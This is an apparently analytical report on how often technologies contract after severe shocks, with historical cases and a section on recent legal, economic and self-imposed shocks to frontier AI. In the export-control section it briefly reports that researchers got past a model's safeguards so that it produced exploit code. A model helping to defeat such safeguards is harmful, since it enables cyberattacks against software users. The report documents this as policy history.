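| 1 (no selection) | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 11% | 6% |

Nobody has measured r, but some evidence suggests that it is well above 1. For example, the table includes New York's short-term rental rules, which are the best known, but researchers have also estimated the effects of rules in Boston, Chicago, Philadelphia and Irvine. Rentals fell by half or more in New York and Boston, and by 16 to 29 percent in the other three cities. If a fall of at least half counts as a contraction, the rate is one in one for New York alone but two in five for all five cities.

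Mass lawsuits against device makers are another example. Galasso and Luo's study of leading companies included these suits whether or not they became famous. The study found that the rate of new products fell temporarily and by less than half, a much milder effect than what happened to Bendectin or the Copper-7 coil.

Obscure contractions are missing too, and including them would raise the rate. Vinichenko and colleagues note that many countries stopped burning oil for electricity after the oil shocks of the 1970s, but few people think of oil-fired power as a technology that collapsed. Some minor medicines and specialised materials must also have disappeared without anyone writing their history.

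The FDA's review of older medicines under the 1962 drug law offers a rough check that isn't limited to famous cases, since it covered obscure products too. About 31 percent of the products failed the review and lost their approval. The comparison is loose because the FDA judged that these products did not work, and a court or regulator might treat a useful technology more gently.

A value of r between two and five seems reasonable on this evidence. It implies that after a severe shock, either use or new production halves in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, and use itself halves in roughly 10 to 25 percent. These ranges depend on a judgement about selection, and they do not include the uncertainty that comes from having only 16 cases.

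### How often contractions reverse

Technologies that contract rarely recover within a decade. Seven of the nine contractions began more than ten years ago, and none of those seven technologies regained its old level within ten years. The formula gives a 6 percent chance of such a recovery, with a range from zero to 29 percent. Short-term rentals in New York and peer-to-peer lending in China contracted too recently to include, though neither shows signs of recovering.

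This figure may also be skewed toward famous cases, because a technology that fell by half and recovered in three years would have attracted less attention than Concorde. Bitcoin mining nearly followed this pattern, and it would have counted as a contraction if measured by its lowest month instead of by year.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* supports the view that lost ground is hard to make up. It examines several hundred graphs of technologies' cost, output or performance, looking for pauses caused by an outside event and followed by faster growth than before the pause. The only example it found was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose quickly when drivers began using jet engines. Most of the graphs show cost or performance, so they are weaker evidence about the number of users. The paper suggests that temporary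 bans tend to become permanent, and that investors and skilled workers leave during a pause and return slowly, if at all.

### The chance in any one year

The rates so far apply to a technology that has already met a severe shock. For one that has not, the chance of a contraction is much lower, because a shock has to come first:

chance of a contraction = chance of a severe shock × chance that it leads to a contraction

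Estimating this requires a list of technologies that includes those that never had trouble. HATCH, which covers 130 technologies, gives an idea of how long such a list would be. If the nine contractions were the only ones among those 130, the estimate would be 9.5 / 131, or 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 12 percent. Counting only the six falls in use gives 5 percent, with a range of 2 to 9 percent.

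Those percentages cover a technology's whole history. If the 130 technologies had been in use for an average of 40 years, they would have 5,200 years of use between them. Nine contractions in 5,200 years is about 0.17 percent a year, or one a year for every 580 technologies. Sixteen severe shocks is about 0.3 percent a year. The 0.17 percent is therefore lower than the 56 percent mostly because severe shocks are rare.

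The yearly figure is much rougher than the others because the nine contractions did not come from HATCH. Bendectin was a single medicine, and New York's rentals were one city's share of a worldwide service. If products that specific count as technologies, there are many thousands of them, since the FDA's review alone covered more than 3,400 medicines. The number of contractions would grow too, but nobody knows by how much. Counting only broad technologies, such as nuclear power or video recorders, would remove several of the nine contractions and also reduce the total number of technologies.

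Coal plants give a better estimate of the yearly rate, because Lægreid and colleagues followed every country in their sample year by year, whether or not coal was declining there. They found 22 peaks in 1,822 country-years, or 1.2 percent a year, about seven times the rate estimated from the table. But they used a looser definition, counting a country if its capacity fell by 10 percent from its highest level and had not recovered by the end of the data. They also counted each country separately, and many of the peaks did not follow a sudden shock. Peaks were about equally frequent in each decade since 1970, although alternatives to coal became cheaper and concern about the climate grew. They were more likely in rich democracies with little corruption and slow growth in electricity demand, so even for one technology, an average rate would mislead a forecaster about any particular country.

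## When use falls, do know-how and best performance fall too?

Forecasts of capability concern best performance, but most of the historical falls are in use or output. Six of the nine technologies that contracted allow a comparison of best performance before and after. The other three (Bendectin, Chinese peer-to-peer loans and New York's short-term rentals) do not, because the product was either on offer or not.

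| Technology | Fall in use or output | Best performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | 100% | Top airliner speed fell by more than half |
| Reactors, US | 100% of orders | Existing reactors produced more, new ones cost far more |
| Small aircraft, US | 92% | The Cessna 172 that returned in 1996 was about as fast as the 1986 version |
| Contraceptive coils, US | About 70% | Worse in the US for about two years, unchanged abroad |
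| Music file sharing, US | About 70% | Rival programs still worked |
| Optical fibre | About 50% of investment | Capacity per strand kept rising |

Best performance fell worldwide in only one of the six cases, supersonic airliners. The formula used for the contraction rate gives an estimate of 21 percent, but the range is wide, from 2 to 56 percent.

Best performance more often improved slowly than fell. Laboratories first sent about one terabit of data per second through a single optical fibre in 1996 and about ten in 2001, but did not reach 100 until 2011. The telecoms crash probably explains only part of the slowdown, because engineers were also approaching a physical limit.

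Progress can also slow while use holds steady, as it did for implants after 1990 and for prescription drugs after 1962. Use is therefore an unreliable guide to performance, whether use falls or holds steady.

### Forgetting at Lockheed

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Recessions and a very similar rival, the DC-10, made orders erratic, so output varied between four and 42 planes a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* analysed Lockheed's figures for the labour used on each plane. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, instead of continuing to fall as they would on an ordinary learning curve.

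Benkard explained the rise by letting experience decay:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes finished last month

Lockheed kept an estimated 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, so it lost about 39 percent each year unless new production replaced it.

Suppose a factory finishes four planes a month for years and loses 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month. Its experience settles at 4 / 0.04 = 100 planes, where monthly losses equal gains. If output then halves, experience drifts down towards 50. Benkard found that doubling experience cut labour by 35 to 40 percent, so halving it would eventually raise the hours per plane by 54 to 67 percent. If no experience were lost, lower output would only slow the fall in cost.

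Benkard tested other explanations, including a three-month strike in 1977, changes in the pace of production and higher wages, but none fitted as well. Part of the rise came from a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, because only about 70 percent of the experience from older versions carried over to it.

Workers held much of the know-how, and the union contract moved them between jobs. Senior staff could claim better jobs when vacancies opened and displace junior staff during layoffs, so one change could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. The figures don't show whether know-how was lost because workers forgot it or because they left. They also cover only one aircraft, and measure its production cost, not its performance.

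### Estimates from other industries

Grubler and Nemet (2012) reviewed such estimates in *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation* and found that industries that depend on research typically lose 10 to 40 percent of their knowledge a year. The last column of the table applies each rate to ten years in which nobody adds new knowledge.

| Field | Loss per year | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
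| Engineering design firms | Under 5% | More than 60% |
| Wind power patents, US | 10% | 35% |
| Drugs and chemicals | 15–20% | 11–20% |
| Solar panels, Japan | 30% | 3% |
| Aircraft and wartime ships, US | 40% | Under 1% |
| Service businesses such as pizza chains | 95% | Almost nothing |

These rates combine knowledge lost when the people who hold it leave with knowledge made obsolete by better methods. The estimates for solar panels and wind patents mostly measure obsolescence, so a high rate there is a sign of fast progress and doesn't show how quickly a halted industry gets worse.

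The rates of knowledge loss for aircraft and ships are more relevant to a contraction, but they are uncertain. One study of wartime cargo ships estimated a loss of 4 to 6 percent a month, while another study of the same ships estimated 26 percent. After a year, about half of the knowledge would remain at the lower rates and about 3 percent at the higher one.

In wind power, knowledge lasted much longer when it was written down. Knowledge in widely cited patents lost about 10 percent of its value a year, but operators of Californian wind farms in the 1980s and 1990s lost half of what they learned from running them in less than three months. Bankruptcies were frequent, staff kept leaving and few people recorded what they had tried. In contrast, engineering design firms filed their old drawings, lost about 3 percent of their staff a year and forgot very little.

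Good records also preserved know-how in solar-thermal power, which uses the sun's heat to drive a turbine. After California's plants opened in the 1980s, nobody built another commercial plant for 15 years. The builder went bankrupt, and the US government almost ended its research programme. But national laboratories had studied how the plants performed, and their reports contained much of what engineers needed to design new ones.

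Unsteady funding wastes knowledge too. Grubler and Nemet assumed that 20 percent of knowledge is lost each year. They calculated that only $22 billion, or 9 percent, of the $236 billion that a group of mostly rich countries spent on nuclear research from 1974 to 2007 was still useful at the end, because spending had peaked in 1982 and then collapsed. A budget that started small and grew by 4 percent a year would have left the same amount of useful research for a total of about $100 billion. The calculation is only an illustration, since it treats every dollar of research as equally productive.

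### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, needed more of it to refurbish W76s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

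The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos weapons journal, reports that staff rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead needed the impurity. Staff changed the process to put the impurity back, and did not finish certifying the new process until 2008.

The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problem cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready. The total was about 3 percent of what the NNSA estimated it had spent on refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008.

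Lost knowledge was only one cause. GAO found that the NNSA had recognised the risk in 2000 but managed it badly. The new plant opened about a year late, work at a small test plant stopped for lack of money, and the agency stopped looking for a substitute until 2007. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had made it harder to restart production. It described the new material as at least as good as the original. The Center itself blamed mismanagement rather than a shortage of expertise.

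The auditors' account is more convincing because the agency had reason to play down the loss. Even so, the know-how for making Fogbank was recovered within eight years, because the Navy insisted on the original material and the government paid for the work.

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores for warheads and has also closed, left detailed records of every process. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) reports that weapons staff still rely on them. The laboratory now has an AI tool that searches more than two million weapons documents, but it still trains people in person in skills that no manual contains.

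### Does less deployment mean less development?

AI Impacts argues that limiting a technology's deployment also limits its development. If a rule or public opposition reduces the number of units built, costs fall more slowly, as the learning rate implies, and engineers get fewer chances to experiment. The technology stays expensive and hard to trust, so fewer people want it, and output drops again.

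The group's main example is nuclear power. American plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and opposition raised costs and cut the number of reactors. The group sees a similar trap in geoengineering, where opponents cite a lack of safety evidence that they partly caused by blocking experiments.

Lockheed's record supports the idea that know-how fades when production falls. The company lost experience during a slump in orders, and each plane then took more labour to build even as output recovered. Nuclear power fits this pattern less well. Reactor construction costs in the US rose fastest while utilities were still building dozens of reactors, so a lack of building can't have started the increase, though it probably raised costs when the industry started building again at Vogtle.

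The argument also assumes that no other country keeps producing the technology. Canadian doctors kept prescribing the drug that Americans knew as Bendectin, so in 2013 the FDA could approve a product that patients had continued to use for decades. South Korea and China kept building reactors while the United States did not.

Written designs are easier to pass on than skills. By early 2019, Chinese builders had finished four reactors of the Westinghouse design used at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but that did not give the workers at Vogtle the experience they lacked. France's reactor builder took no orders between 1992 and its project at Olkiluoto in Finland, and Grubler and Nemet report doubts about whether it still had the skills for routine tasks such as checking concrete.

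Software is the easiest technology to copy. FrostWire, for example, reused LimeWire's code. The loop that AI Impacts describes should therefore be weakest for products that anyone can copy from a file, and strongest for products that workers learn to make by making them. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI, which developers may be able to build with little deployment.

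Best performance can also fall while know-how survives, since air forces went on flying supersonic jets after Concorde retired.

### When a contraction is deep and lasting

Six conditions recur in the cases where a technology fell furthest and stayed down.

- Few producers make it, so one company's departure can end supply, as when Airbus stopped supporting Concorde.
- It comes in large, indivisible projects. A maker of small items can cut output by 90 percent and keep a tenth of its staff practising, but a reactor builder with no orders has no project to practise on. Grubler and Nemet add that small-unit technologies seem to learn about twice as fast as large ones, because producers can experiment on millions of units instead of dozens.
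- The skills are in people and not in files, as with Fogbank.
- The major countries agree, so producers can't move. Bitcoin miners escaped China's ban because other governments let them in.
- An acceptable substitute exists. Parents had none for the whooping-cough vaccine, so they kept buying it at several times the old price.
- No state buyer wants it for its own purposes. A state's money is not enough, as the Soviet Union's supersonic airliner showed, but the US Navy needed Fogbank and China's government wanted reactors.

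The table applies these conditions to eight of the cases. The ratings are judgements.

| Technology | Few producers | Large projects | Skills in people | Major countries agreed | Substitute | No state buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reactors, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small aircraft, US | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
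| Bendectin, US | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peer-to-peer lending, China | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gene therapy | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Video recorders, US | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bitcoin mining | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Supersonic airliners and American reactors meet at least five conditions, and both went decades without new orders. Video recorders and Bitcoin mining meet one each and were growing again within a year. These cases don't test the list, because the conditions were drawn from them. Chinese peer-to-peer lending is the clearest exception. It meets only two conditions but still vanished, because the Chinese government was willing to close every platform. Peer-to-peer lending continued in the United States, so the conditions seem more informative about whether a technology declines worldwide than about whether it can collapse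 in one country.

Research on energy technologies offers an independent check. *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* proposes four "decline functions", meaning processes that weaken an established technology, and traces them through light bulbs, heating oil, nuclear power and petrol and diesel cars:

| Decline function | What happens | Nearest condition on the list |
|---|---|---|
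| Delegitimation | The public and the law stop accepting the technology | Major countries agree (in part) |
| Guidance toward exit | Expectations worsen and prominent firms leave | Few producers |
| Market decline | Demand falls, often because a rival is better or cheaper | Acceptable substitute |
| Resource demobilization | Money, staff and suppliers become hard to find | Skills in people, no state buyer |

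All four appeared in every case. Delegitimation tended to come early and market decline late, and the four often reinforced one another. In nuclear power, falling demand, departing firms and the loss of money and staff formed a cycle. According to the paper, nuclear power has held up best where the state plays a larger part in building and running plants, as in Russia and China, which supports including a state buyer.

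The six conditions leave out public distrust, which helped to shrink the use of coils in America and made reactors harder to build. But distrust alone isn't enough to make a technology shrink. Gene therapy survived the distrust that followed Jesse Gelsinger's death, partly because patients with fatal inherited diseases had no good alternative.

None of the four functions corresponds to project size, probably because they describe how a decline unfolds, not which technologies are prone to decline. They are also based only on technologies already in decline, so we can't tell from them how often the same pressures fail to cause a decline. The paper leaves open whether the four functions are sufficient, and it notes that some declines reverse, as the decline of vinyl records did.

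## What legal and economic shocks has frontier AI met so far?

Between 2023 and early December 2026, AI companies faced lawsuits, a government order that took a model offline, hostile local votes and, at OpenAI, a pause in revenue growth. None of this halved the use of frontier AI. One deployed AI product, the driverless taxi service run by General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, did shrink.

### Cruise and Waymo

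In August 2023 California let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

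The order covered only California, but Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city two days later. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 some cars returned to the road with people behind the wheel. That December GM stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

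Cruise's fines did far less damage than losing its permits and the trust of the officials who could restore them. It paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false accident report, and $112,500 to a California commission. Together, the fines came to about 0.02 percent of what GM had spent on Cruise.

Waymo kept its permits. It provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in August 2023, 100,000 a year later, 250,000 by April 2025 and more than 400,000 by early 2026, so American robotaxi use as a whole grew quickly after the shock. Cruise resembles Napster in that it was one company's service and its users had alternatives.

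### A model taken offline for 19 days

Governments have also blocked chatbots, so far only briefly. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service there four weeks later. A larger interruption came on 12 June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier. The controls also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the action as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

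The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off every user, and as with Cruise, the service shrank by more than the order required.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order didn't cover. If that is right, the order removed little risk, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim. The company also warned, in a statement carried by the British radio station LBC,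 that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often, so users were still slightly worse off after the ban ended.

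Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and its revenue did not fall. Revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen 2026) puts first-half revenue at $16.3 billion, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the 45 percent rise from the second quarter disappointing and blames stronger rivals and customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable's data.

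### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's other dispute with the government has lasted longer. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and in early 2026 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier out of defence work.

The designation rests on two laws, and courts have split over it. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation, according to the case timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic had asked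 the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in 2025, was worth at most $200 million, or about 1 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic more than that if defence contractors also stop using Claude. Despite any such loss, the company's total revenue has kept growing.

### What the authors' settlement cost

The largest known legal bill in the industry comes from a copyright suit that three authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on their books. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest, with a trial set for December (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author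 Copyright Settlement* (2025)).

A judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books in July 2026. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and they have claimed 91 percent of those books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model.

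The size of the settlement relative to revenue depends heavily on the date, because the company was growing so fast.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 129% |
| Yearly rate in July 2025 | $4 billion | 38% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 9% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.1 billion | 4.5% |

When Anthropic signed the settlement, it equaled more than a third of a year's revenue. That is close to the legal burden on products that nearly disappeared. Lederle's surcharge for legal risk was almost half the price of its whooping-cough vaccine, and small-aircraft makers estimated their liability costs at 60 to 90 percent of the price of a typical new plane. A year later, the settlement equaled about eight days of Anthropic's revenue.

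Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was a fixed amount, so it shrank relative to sales as the company gained customers. Aircraft makers' liabilities grew relative to sales, because claims over old planes continued while sales collapsed. Anthropic also kept spending on development after the settlement. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later.

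The potential damages were much larger than the settlement. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. For 482,000 books the maximum is

482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion

or 18 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time, a multiple close to that in the whooping-cough vaccine suits. A jury would hardly have awarded the maximum, but a company that could lose 18 years of revenue at trial has good reason to settle.

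The authors' case against Anthropic is one of dozens that copyright owners have brought against AI companies, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Music publishers first sued Anthropic in 2023 over about 500 works. They filed a second suit in January 2026, seeking more than $3 billion. The publishers expect the second suit to be among the largest copyright cases of its kind in the United States, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports. The full $3 billion would equal about 9 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

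Small companies can't absorb such costs. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that sold an AI tool for legal research, closed in early 2021 because a copyright suit by the publisher Thomson Reuters had left it unable to raise money. The court did not rule on the main copyright question until 2025. Copyright suits may therefore reduce the number of AI companies more than they reduce the use of AI.

### Chatbot harm and insurance

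Injury lawsuits could grow as more people use AI, as aircraft claims did with flying. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar suit against OpenAI, and more families sued the company that November.

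The suits did reduce one kind of use. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The company had said that fewer than a tenth of its users were minors. Meanwhile, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026.

Insurers have been more cautious than users. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business that uses a chatbot to advise its customers may therefore have to bear the risk of harmful advice itself.

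The AI companies face the same gap. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*). Franzen adds that some of Anthropic's contracts with outside evaluators leave it with uncapped liability for certain claims, and that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about its consumer protection and product safety. Companies that list their shares have to disclose every serious risk, so these warnings are weak evidence of what they expect. The lack of cover is better evidence, since insurers make money by selling policies.

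The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over defective AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it. The directive also covers destroyed data and medically recognised psychological harm, and it abolishes the caps on total damages that some countries had set. It exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

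American courts made a similar change in the 1960s and 1970s, before the claims against aircraft and vaccine makers. European claimants seldom get jury trials or punitive damages, so awards will probably be smaller than in the United States. Nobody can measure the cost until courts have decided some cases, which will take years.

### Bans and licences that have not taken effect

The EU's AI Act will impose a form of licensing on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by requiring providers to document, test and register these systems. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, most of which were due in August 2026. The first group now starts on 2 December 2027 and the rest on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules mostly affect particular applications, so even without the delay they would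 have put less pressure on frontier models than on the companies that build products with them.

A much larger legal shock is under discussion in the United States. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) argues that existing systems already have the listed traits. If so, the bill would ban a product with more than a billion users, and none of the historical cases involved a ban on that scale.

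Congress has not passed the bill. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Casar has prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but that it would still need President Trump's signature.

Local voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data centre construction in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), objections included electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

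The votes are too recent for any fall in construction to appear in the figures. Builders can usually move a project to another county, as Bitcoin miners moved to other countries, but a new site needs its own permits and power connection. If the rejections spread, delays could become expensive, as they did for nuclear plants.

### Flat revenue at OpenAI

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $70 billion reported in September included partners' sales in full, so the lower figure does not mean that revenue fell.

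In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It spent about $2.10 for each dollar of revenue. A company with losses this large depends on investors, and a sudden loss of their confidence would be an economic shock even if customers stayed.

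Two flat months at one company are not an economic shock, a contraction or a stall. Demand for frontier AI also seems to have shifted between companies, since Anthropic grew in the same quarter, though more slowly than before.

The greater exposure is companies' spending commitments. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, including leases that run for up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend up to about $740 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. This investment has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

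Anthropic's commitments are smaller in total but larger relative to its sales. Mowshowitz puts its promised spending on computing at about $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. That annual cost is 37 percent of annualised third-quarter revenue and far larger than the authors' settlement. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them have no long-term commitment. The company must pay for its computers even if those customers leave.

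Anthropic has some financial protection. It had $131 billion on hand, and its operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of the year. Its filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly because the notes it had sold to investors rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Its operating loss was $693 million.

AI companies are in a similar position to the telephone companies before the 2000 crash, except that they have so far often run short of capacity instead of building a surplus. Franzen reports that Anthropic has asked cloud providers for more capacity than they would supply.

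### Limits that companies set themselves

Developers have imposed some restrictions on frontier AI themselves. These are neither legal nor economic shocks, but they also reduce what people can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

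The restriction on the general public lasted less than three months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). The version with fewer safeguards remained restricted, and in September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

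On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

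In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced that Anthropic would release no new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues, and customers keep the models they already have.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the delay but wanted a full pause. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

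A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's stock market filing as ruling out most such steps unless the whole industry took them. Anthropic alone then delayed its training, while preparing to sell shares. The delay is therefore somewhat better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise would be, but Anthropic can end it at any time, and no rival has to follow.

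## How should the historical rate change forecasts of AI capability?

To use the historical contraction rate in a forecast, forecasters have to estimate the steps between a shock and its effect on the best models, because that effect varies widely. Anthropic has postponed a training run by six weeks, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A worldwide ban on training could delay them by years.

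For a shock to delay AI progress, it has to be severe and cause a contraction. The contraction has to bind every leading country, or the work can continue elsewhere. It also has to reduce research spending, and the lost spending has to delay progress. The table gives a rough value for each step over the three years to the end of 2029. The value for whether a severe shock causes a contraction comes from the historical cases, and the others are judgements.

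| Step | Rough value |
|---|---|
| A severe legal or economic shock hits frontier AI | 50% |
| The shock halves use or new production | 30% |
| The contraction binds both the United States and China | 25% |
| Pass-through to growth in research computing | Nearly all if it binds both, about half if it binds one |
| Resulting delay to the best models | About 8 years if it binds both, about 1 year if it binds one |

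The first two values give a 15 percent chance of a contraction by the end of 2029, made up of about 4 percent for a contraction that binds both countries and 11 percent for a contraction that binds just one.

### The chance of a shock and a contraction

The average technology suffers a severe shock roughly once in 300 years of use. Frontier AI is far more exposed. The American government has already taken one model offline, and a bill in Congress would ban some systems. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, either because progress frightens politicians or because harmful incidents continue.

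An economic shock is also plausible. AI companies and their suppliers were approaching $1 trillion a year in capital spending, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and much of that spending depends on future revenue. A 50 percent chance of a severe shock within three years is therefore reasonable, though 30 or 70 percent would be just as easy to defend.

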